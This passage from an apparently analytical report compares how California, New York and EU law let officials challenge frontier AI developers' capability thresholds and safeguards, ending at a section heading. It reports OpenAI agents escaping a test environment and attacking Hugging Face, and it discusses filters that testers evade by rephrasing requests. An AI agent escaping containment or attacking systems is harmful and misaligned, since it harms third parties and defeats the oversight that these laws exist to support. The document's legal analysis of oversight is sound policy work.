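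The lawsuit gives the state a better way to settle the matter. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can rule on whether a redaction is justified. Discovery is slow, and OpenAI can contest each request. But it could produce records that no frontier developer has had to show a California official under SB 53, such as evidence of what staff knew about the test environment before they ran the test.

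Pusateri also replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, because a polluter usually cannot excuse itself by pointing to other polluters. It may be a stronger defence to the unfairness claim if OpenAI can show that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. The suit may also discourage less forthcoming competitors from disclosing containment failures if disclosure supplies the evidence for a lawsuit. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such failures.

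Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has since filed a response in court.

### Could a court order rewrite a framework?

An injunction could change a framework in practice without mentioning it. Suppose the judge orders OpenAI to test any model with advanced hacking skills only on machines cut off from the internet, with staff watching throughout. OpenAI could leave weaker wording in its framework, but it would have to follow the order or risk being held in contempt. The order would also need to define "advanced hacking skills" so that OpenAI could tell which models it covered, and that definition would be a capability threshold set by a judge.

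The state may not win an order of that kind. If Bonta proves only the deception claims, the judge might only forbid the misleading statements, and OpenAI could comply by correcting what it tells the public. Even if he proves that the safeguards were inadequate, an order to use "adequate" ones would be too vague to enforce. Someone would have to propose specific measures, and the judge, who has no technical staff, would have to choose between each side's experts. Measures that look sensible in 2027 might also be out of date a year later, and one of the parties would then have to go back to court.

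A settlement could go further than a judgment, because OpenAI might accept outside audits or a monitor in exchange for ending the case. Bonta has already negotiated safeguards with the company once. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that commits OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. OpenAI presumably needs the state's consent to change that agreement, although it can amend its own framework at any time.

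### How a lawsuit differs from regulatory review

A regulator that reviews frameworks can examine every developer's safeguards before anything goes wrong. Bonta opened his formal investigation after the break-in, and the complaint came four months after the attack. An attorney general can legally act earlier, because the Unfair Competition Law allows an injunction against a practice that a company only proposes to adopt, and a misleading statement can break the law before anyone is hurt. But an attorney general without access to the test environment is unlikely to learn that it is unsafe until an agent escapes from it.

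An order would bind only OpenAI. Google and Anthropic would no doubt study it, but it would not require either to change its safeguards. A regulator with rulemaking power could apply the same requirement to all three companies.

The state also carries the burden of proof. Bonta must show that OpenAI's safeguards were probably inadequate, and OpenAI can keep testing during the case unless the judge temporarily orders it to stop. Under a system of prior approval, the developer would have to persuade the regulator that its safeguards were good enough before it began testing. If experts disagreed and the evidence were evenly balanced, OpenAI would win in court but might have been refused a permit.

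## New York: registration, questions and rule-making

New York's law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), copies much of SB 53 but adds an office that can make rules. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no New York official has yet been able to use its powers over frameworks to challenge a threshold or safeguard.

A new office and the Attorney General will share the work. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT registers large developers, receives their reports and may write rules, while the Attorney General takes developers to court. DIGIT can impose fines only over registration and fees, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework would face the Attorney General.

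New York's enacted text, Senate Bill 8828, has the same computing and revenue cut-offs as California's SB 53, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same duty to comply with a published framework. Developers still choose their own thresholds, but New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California's legislators deleted a similar phrase. A developer that promised safeguards once a model became "seriously dangerous" would find that wording harder to defend in New York, although a lenient threshold would still satisfy the requirement if it were described in detail.

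### The standard that the legislature gave up

In June 2025 the legislature passed a much stronger bill. It would have required large developers to have safeguards against unreasonable risks of "critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that created such a risk, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to another law firm's summary, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human.

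Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but a text of the bill on the New York State Senate's website required those protocols to specify "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. A court could have judged safeguards against that wording, which developers could not have revised. The state could therefore have sued over weak safeguards even if the developer had fully followed its protocol. Setting a high threshold would have given a developer little protection, because the ban on release depended on the risk a model created, not on whether the model had crossed the developer's threshold.

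Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to the New York politics outlet City & State (2025), her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53. Berman and Oberfield, in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), judged that the changes had considerably reduced the bill's reach and attributed them to business concerns. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

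Her complaint had some merit, because "unreasonable risk" leaves developers guessing until a court rules, and experts disagree about how dangerous particular models are. But the amended Act drops that standard without setting another for safeguards. Its more specific duties concern what developers must publish and report.

The state lost other powers in the rewrite. The original version gave the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with $500 million in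 annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation fell from 6% of revenue to 0.6%.

### What DIGIT receives and what it may ask

Before a large developer builds, releases or runs a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT and pay its share of the office's costs. The Act gives DIGIT no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so the requirement resembles a licence but is weaker. The developer must supply its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. After a hearing, DIGIT may fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company of this size.

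DIGIT will also receive quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer may ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT has to agree to it, whereas in California the developer chooses one. DIGIT may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

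Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the two states define these incidents the same way, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not have qualified in New York either.

The Act does not require developers to send DIGIT their frameworks. The office can read them on the companies' websites, with the same redactions the public sees.

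DIGIT may ask about a framework, but the Act does not clearly oblige anyone to answer. Each developer must name a contact responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office. The Act sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for silence, and it does not mention subpoenas, inspections or access to models. A false answer would be riskier than not answering, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements.

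The disclosure statement may give DIGIT a better way to get answers. It must contain "all the information required by the office", and the law firm Davis Polk takes this to mean that the department can demand more than the listed items (*New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026)). DIGIT could try adding a developer's current thresholds and latest test scores to the form. A developer that then raised a threshold would have to renew its statement, because the information in it would have changed materially.

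Developers would have a serious objection to such a form. Every item on the statutory list identifies a company or its owners, or gives officials a contact. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific items around it, so a judge might well conclude that the phrase does not cover test scores.

DIGIT can also give its opinion in the annual report it must send to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028. The report includes recommended changes to the law and any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT must anonymise what it reports about incidents and leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details. Within those limits, it seems free to write that a named company's biological threshold is too high, but the company would not have to act on the criticism. The Act does not require DIGIT to assess each framework or publish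 its conclusions.

### Could a DIGIT rule set a threshold?

Section 1429 of the Act authorises DIGIT to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency, such as having developers send their frameworks to the office. DWT and Morrison Foerster both call the power broad, but neither addresses whether DIGIT could use it to prescribe a threshold or a safeguard.

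On a narrow reading, it could not. Implementing a provision means filling in its details, and the Act's provisions on frameworks require developers to describe, publish and follow their own choices. The Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which implies that the developer chooses them. All the examples in section 1429 concern information. The history also supports this reading, since the legislature had a standard for safeguards in 2025 and repealed it.

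New York's courts have taken that kind of history seriously. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's ban on smoking in many public places. The agency had a broad mandate to protect public health, but the court held that it could not settle a policy on which legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer challenging a DIGIT rule on safeguards would surely cite the case.

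The broad reading relies on the words "as needed" and on the purpose of thresholds under the Act, which is to identify whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer's threshold is too high to do that, DIGIT could argue that it needs a rule to make the provision work. Section 1429 also mentions safety separately from transparency, and in its findings the legislature expects developers to take care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The department has written demanding technical rules before. Its cybersecurity regulation, in force since 2017, requires banks and insurers to use particular protections, including multi-factor authentication. But the department wrote that regulation for industries it already supervised, under different statutes.

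The narrow reading is probably right about numerical thresholds and specific safeguards. A rule requiring every developer to set its biological threshold at 60% on a named test, or to use a particular kind of filter, would restore much of what the legislature removed.

Without going that far, DIGIT could still define "in detail" so that a framework must name the tests behind each threshold and the scores that count as crossing it. It could define a "material modification", which SB 53 leaves open, and require developers to notify the office on the day they change a threshold. It could also require developers to submit their frameworks without redactions, because the Act allows redactions only in documents that a developer publishes. Developers would resist this last rule unless DIGIT could keep the text secret. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records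 requests but does not mention frameworks, so developers would have to rely on New York's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

The hardest case would be a rule requiring thresholds low enough to catch any model capable of contributing to a catastrophe. A court could uphold such a rule or strike it down. The rule would not prescribe a number, and DIGIT could claim that it only restated the statute's purpose, but to apply it, DIGIT would have to judge whether a threshold was good enough.

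No DIGIT rule on frameworks was known by early December 2026. Davis Polk notes that DIGIT must give notice of a proposed rule and take comments on it. Even a rule proposed in December would probably not be final when the Act takes effect, unless DIGIT used an emergency procedure.

### What the Attorney General can enforce

New York can penalize developers on the same grounds as California, including failure to publish a "compliant" document and failure to follow their own frameworks.

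DIGIT's rules could make these grounds more useful. California's Attorney General must argue what "compliant" means with little guidance from the statute. If DIGIT validly required every framework to give a test and a score for each threshold, New York's Attorney General could argue that a framework without them was not compliant.

The Act's penalty section does not authorize orders to change a framework or withdraw a model. But the Act preserves remedies under other laws, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. A developer that kept releasing models without the safeguards it had promised might therefore face an injunction as well as a fine. Section 63(12) would be harder to use against a poor threshold, since setting one is not in itself illegal.

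Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. New York's general whistleblower law gives some protection to workers, including many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An engineer who reported a false test score would have a good claim to protection, but one who reported only that the company's threshold seemed too high would have to show a specific danger.

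### Preparations in autumn 2026

DIGIT began as a proposal for a central digital safety authority in Hochul's January 2026 policy programme, according to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026). On 21 September she announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, as reported by Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Because the office made this hire only three months before the law took effect, it is unlikely to examine many frameworks closely in early 2027.

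DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In the same week, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers are to test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks (Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*). The centre could give DIGIT expertise that a small office lacks. But the RAISE Act does not entitle the centre to see unreleased models, so it would have to test public ones or persuade developers to cooperate.

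Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI unit, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and be headed by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)). The unit was still hiring. It will also help to enforce laws on chatbots and harmful intimate images, advise other investigators and develop policy proposals, so it will have to divide its time between frontier frameworks and a lot of other work.

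At the September announcement, Hochul raised the possibility of going beyond the Act. She said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would shut a system down, and might require them. She gave no date for a bill or a rule. If DIGIT tried to require a kill switch under section 1429, it would face the same objection as with any other mandatory safeguard, so Hochul would probably need new legislation.

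A shutdown requirement would also leave open who decides when to shut a model down. If the developer decides, its own thresholds would still determine when a model is dangerous enough to stop. A regulator that could order a shutdown would have a form of override power, even if it could not change the framework.

### The test case in New York

In the original case, the developer promises safeguards for any model that scores 60% or higher, then releases one that scored 68% without adding them. From January, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, much as in California.

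In Variant 1, where the threshold was 80% from the start, the developer has kept its promises, and a detailed framework would comply. DIGIT could criticise the threshold in its 2028 report, long after the release. Under the 2025 bill, the Attorney General could have argued that releasing the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the threshold. This would have been hard to prove, because the state would have had to show what a model with that score could help someone do outside a test.

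Variant 2, in which the developer raises its threshold from 60% to 80% two weeks before release, exposes the same weakness in New York as in California, because both states give developers 30 days to publish a change and their reasons for it. A DIGIT rule requiring notice on the day of the change would give the office two weeks to ask why the developer made it. If the developer admitted that the 68% score was the reason, DIGIT could tell the Attorney General but could not delay the release.

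In Variant 3, testers easily get past the developer's filter. If the developer promised only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, the Attorney General could argue that the framework failed to describe in detail how the developer applies them. That argument concerns the framework's text, so the developer might answer it by describing the same weak filter more fully. The 2025 bill would have let the state argue that the filter itself was inadequate.

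## The European Union: a legal standard that a threshold can fail

The European Union still has a legal standard for safeguards, whereas New York's legislature passed one in 2025 and repealed it before it took effect. An EU official who thinks an 80% threshold is too high can therefore ask whether it meets that standard, and a court can check the answer.

The EU standard comes from the AI Act, a regulation that binds developers directly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to fulfil the duty in the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026.

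### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers (developers that put models on the EU market) of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must test these models with methods that reflect the state of the art, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from cyberattacks.

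A poor capability threshold would most likely breach the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable models. Such harm includes reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it gives lawyers no figure to measure a threshold against, such as California's 50 deaths or serious injuries.

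Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention thresholds or frameworks. Recital 114 states that risk mitigation should be continuous, but neither text specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk. A developer could cut a risk by 5% and say it had mitigated the risk. The Code goes further and requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable".

### From framework to model report

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code and published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, most of them divided into measures. Providers that sign the Code are called signatories.

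Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must describe and justify its capability thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers", in its safety framework. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. Finally, it must state whether, and by what process, outsiders such as governments influence its decision to go ahead with a model, so a signatory that gives governments no say can apparently comply by stating that.

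Commitment 4 requires the tiers to describe what a model can do, be measurable and include at least one level that the model has not reached. Signatories must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

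The signatory chooses where each tier lies, but it must justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. When it applies the tiers to a model, it must add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers get around. The signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again.

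Under Commitment 7, the signatory explains that decision in a model report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results, an account of how the signatory ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The Office must receive the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security laws require them. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must send an interim version containing the justification without delay.

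Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It must check whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu's proposal for itemised lists of changes has a similar aim. But the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so the public may never see the full changelog.

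Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to each framework and update within five business days of its being "confirmed", which means that the company has completed its own approval process. The new version does not need the Office's approval to take effect.

### Can the AI Office reject a tier?

Whether a threshold meets the legal standard depends largely on two terms, "state-of-the-art" and "acceptable". A framework must be state-of-the-art, which Samwald and colleagues define as being at the forefront of research, governance and technology. They place this beyond "best practice", which is what model providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risks. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak framework just by showing that its competitors have the same one.

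The Code does not define "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which is circular and seems to leave the decision to the developer.

There are still good arguments that the Office may reject a tier. Tiers must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A tier is not suitable if models become dangerous well below it. The duty to justify the tiers would also be pointless if every justification sufficed. This second argument relies on *effet utile*, the EU law principle that courts should read a rule in a way that gives it practical effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) considers that principle, along with wording, context, purpose and proportionality, when interpreting a different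 part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The AI Office could use the same method to interpret "acceptable".

The Code supports a purposive reading. Its recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The Office could therefore publish guidance on when a biological risk is acceptable, but guidance cannot create a duty that is not in the Act.

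Developers have serious arguments on the other side. The drafters could have written acceptable risk levels into the Code but left them to signatories. The requirement to be state-of-the-art concerns frameworks and the methods for testing models and estimating risks. A developer could use the best available methods, find a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and decide to accept it. Measurement cannot show whether that decision is right. EU courts also expect rules that carry penalties to be reasonably foreseeable, and a developer could argue that nobody had told it what level of risk was too high.

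Outside analysts also stress how much developers decide. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over, and that the Code leaves developers discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks.

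Martino Lena gives an example of how a choice about testing can change what a tier means. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task during a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. A developer that counted refusals as failures would get a lower score for the same model, so it could release a more capable model under the same 60% tier.

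The Office can probably reject a tier if the developer's justification is missing, contradicts the developer's own evidence or ignores well-established research. It would struggle to reject a tier merely because the Office would tolerate less risk than the developer does.

Because tiers must be measurable, the Office may also have an easier argument against some of them. Some thresholds that developers now define in words could meet this requirement, since a trial with volunteers and harmless stand-in tasks can measure, at least roughly, how much a model helps novices. A tier is harder to call measurable if two competent testers could disagree, given the same results, about whether the model had reached it. The Office could object to such a tier without deciding how much risk society should bear.

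It could also challenge the release without disputing the tier. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate the risk, and a tier is only part of the developer's evidence that it did.

No public decision on the meaning of "acceptable" was known by early December 2026. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

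### Signatories and non-signatories

According to its stated objectives, the Code is a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Office could therefore find that a signatory had followed every measure and still breached Article 55. Article 55 grants a presumption of compliance only to developers that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. This differs from Martino Lena's account, in which signing the Code creates the presumption.

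A signatory that ignores the Code breaks a voluntary commitment. This is not in itself a breach of the Act, but the signatory loses its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

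About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on tiers. That chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the other signatories have no tiers to justify.

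Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is still not on the list. Neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, named as non-signatories in January 2026. Article 55 also applies to these companies if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

A non-signatory must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Instead of using tiers, the developer could, for example, estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly and explain why its safeguards make that probability low enough. But the developer has to show that its approach is adequate, whereas in California's case against OpenAI the state has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

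The Code still affects companies that rejected it. GovAI notes that it informs the Commission's assessment of their alternatives, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that they may face heightened scrutiny. A non-signatory whose only biological threshold was far above every signatory's tier would have to explain the difference. But it has not promised to send the Office its framework within five business days, so the Office might have to demand documents under Article 91 just to learn where the threshold was.

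### Could the EU fix the levels?

On 1 August 2025 the Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, as CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Article 53 sets duties for general-purpose models more broadly, such as documentation. The Commission assessed the Code, so its conclusion does not endorse any company's tiers.

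The original EU AI Act let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that national representatives vote on, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Approving the Code this way could have extended its rules to everyone, including Meta. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal obligations and publishes its assessment.

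The Omnibus left open another route, under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may make common rules for carrying out Article 55. Those rules could conceivably include tiers for every provider, although developers would no doubt argue that setting levels goes beyond implementing the Act. The Office would also first have to find the Code inadequate, even though the Commission has endorsed it.

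A harmonised standard could also contain levels. Companies would not have to follow it, but those that did would gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not give them. No harmonised standard for Article 55 was known to have been published by early December 2026. The Omnibus orders the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, but these are for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, not for the duties in Article 55.

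The Code is due for an update at least every two years, according to CADE, so the next would be due by about the summer of 2027. Neither of the two recent proposals for improving it would set a specific threshold level. Martino Lena thinks it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast. She would have the Office list where developers make value judgments, such as how to count refusals, and require them to explain each choice. GovAI makes nine recommendations on biological risk, partly to make evaluations easier to compare across companies.

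Either proposal would make a lenient tier easier to spot. If most developers set their biological tier between 55% and 65% on a shared test and one set it at 80%, the Office could ask that company to explain the difference. Comparison would help much less if every developer's tier were too lenient.

Some agreement may come through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice signatories* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other signatories held their first meeting at the end of January. The group coordinates on guidance and technical developments, so it could influence what the Office comes to regard as state-of-the-art, and the companies would then be helping to interpret the standard that applies to them.

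### The test case under the Code

Suppose the developer in the test case has signed the Code and its model scores 68% on the biological test. The only question here is whether the developer meets the standard. The Office's powers to test models (Article 92), request changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) are a separate matter.

California and New York could do little about Variant 1, where the threshold was 80% from the start. Under the Code, the developer has to show that a tier of 80% keeps the risk acceptable, and its model report must contain the relevant test results. If the developer's own trial found that novices completed dangerous steps far more often with the model's help, the Office could use that result to reject the tier.

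The Office could also argue that the safety margin is too small. The model scored 68%, 12 points below the tier at 80%. If the developer's tests have tended to underestimate its models by 15 points, the true figure could be 83%, and the model would already have crossed the tier. The developer would need to explain why its margin was big enough. But if the evidence were sound and experts disagreed only about what a score of 68% means in a real laboratory, the developer would probably keep its tier.

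In Variant 2, the developer raises the threshold from 60% to 80% two weeks before release. It must send the Office the new framework, with its reasons for the change, within five business days of confirming it. That normally leaves the Office about a week before the release. The Code also requires a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It is unclear whether this deadline applies to updates, but if it does, any change made less than two weeks before the model goes on the market would miss it.

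In its old framework, the company had justified 60% as a level that kept the risk acceptable, so it now has to explain what has changed. New research could be a good explanation, but the model's own score could not. The Code also requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and provide evidence of them on request, so the Office could ask how the company arrived at the new figure.

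The developer's position is weakest in Variant 3, where testers get past its only filter by rephrasing their requests. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, as an example of that pressure. This filter plainly fails that requirement. Having promised only "appropriate" safeguards does not help the developer, because under the same measure appropriate safeguards include sufficiently robust ones. The developer must also describe the filter's limitations in its model report. Measure 5.1 does not bind non-signatories, but they would still have to persuade the Commission that a filter this easy to evade mitigates the risk.

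## The European Union: powers to demand documents, test models and order changes

If an AI Office official concludes that an 80% tier is too lenient, the office still has to get the developer to act. Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission question developers, test their models and demand changes, and Article 101 lets it fine them. These powers go well beyond California's and New York's, but each applies only under its own legal conditions, and none of the articles mentions capability thresholds.

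The Office would usually begin by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and may use its formal powers when those talks are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### From an alert to a request for documents

A formal case can begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must explain its reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can open a case without one.

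Requests for information are the easiest power to use, because the Commission doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing. It may ask for the documents that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer could object that a very broad request goes beyond what the Commission needs. Refusing to explain why it changed a tier would be harder, since the Code already requires it to justify its tiers.

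A developer that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine, unlike one that ignores a question from New York's DIGIT. But even honest records are less useful if the developer tested its model badly, so the Commission may need to test the model itself.

### Testing the model

The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may check whether the developer complies with the Act if the answers to an information request were insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the alert as if it were a condition, but "in particular" suggests that the Office can act without one. On this second ground, the Office could test a worrying model without first asking for documents. In either case,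 it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The European Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. That can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline.

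Developers must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Refusals can distort the results of biological tests, so evaluators could argue that they need a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. The regulation does not mention such versions, but if the developer's own staff use one, the Commission can ask for it too.

The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and train its next model to handle them.

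Outside experts may run the tests. The Commission must judge their independence by considering shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. These rules could be awkward to apply, because the organisations best able to test frontier models often work with the companies that build them. The regulation does not automatically exclude such organisations, but the Commission would have to explain why it trusted them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

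The Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What the Commission can demand under Article 93

Article 93 is the EU's main override power. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". These requests are in effect binding, because a developer that does not comply can be fined.

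Point (a) covers steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. It omits Article 55, which imposes the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but it remained after legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission could probably use point (a) to make a developer document its tests properly, but not easily to make it replace a poor tier.

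Under point (b), the Commission may demand "mitigation measures", but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission therefore does not have to prove that the developer broke the law or that its tier was unacceptable. If a developer admitted in a letter that it raised its tier to avoid paying for safeguards, the admission might support a fine, but the Commission would still have to evaluate the model before it could demand better safeguards under point (b).

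It is less clear whether such an evaluation must include running the model. The Office "may" ask for access, which implies it can sometimes evaluate a model without it. An evaluation based only on the developer's own test results would be quicker, but the developer would probably say it was just another document review.

Point (c) allows the Commission to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These are the harshest measures, yet the only ones with no specific condition attached. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was necessary and proportionate, and a court would surely expect strong evidence before a company had to withdraw a product used by millions of people. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier has said the Commission would take these steps only "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

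### Could the Commission order a lower threshold?

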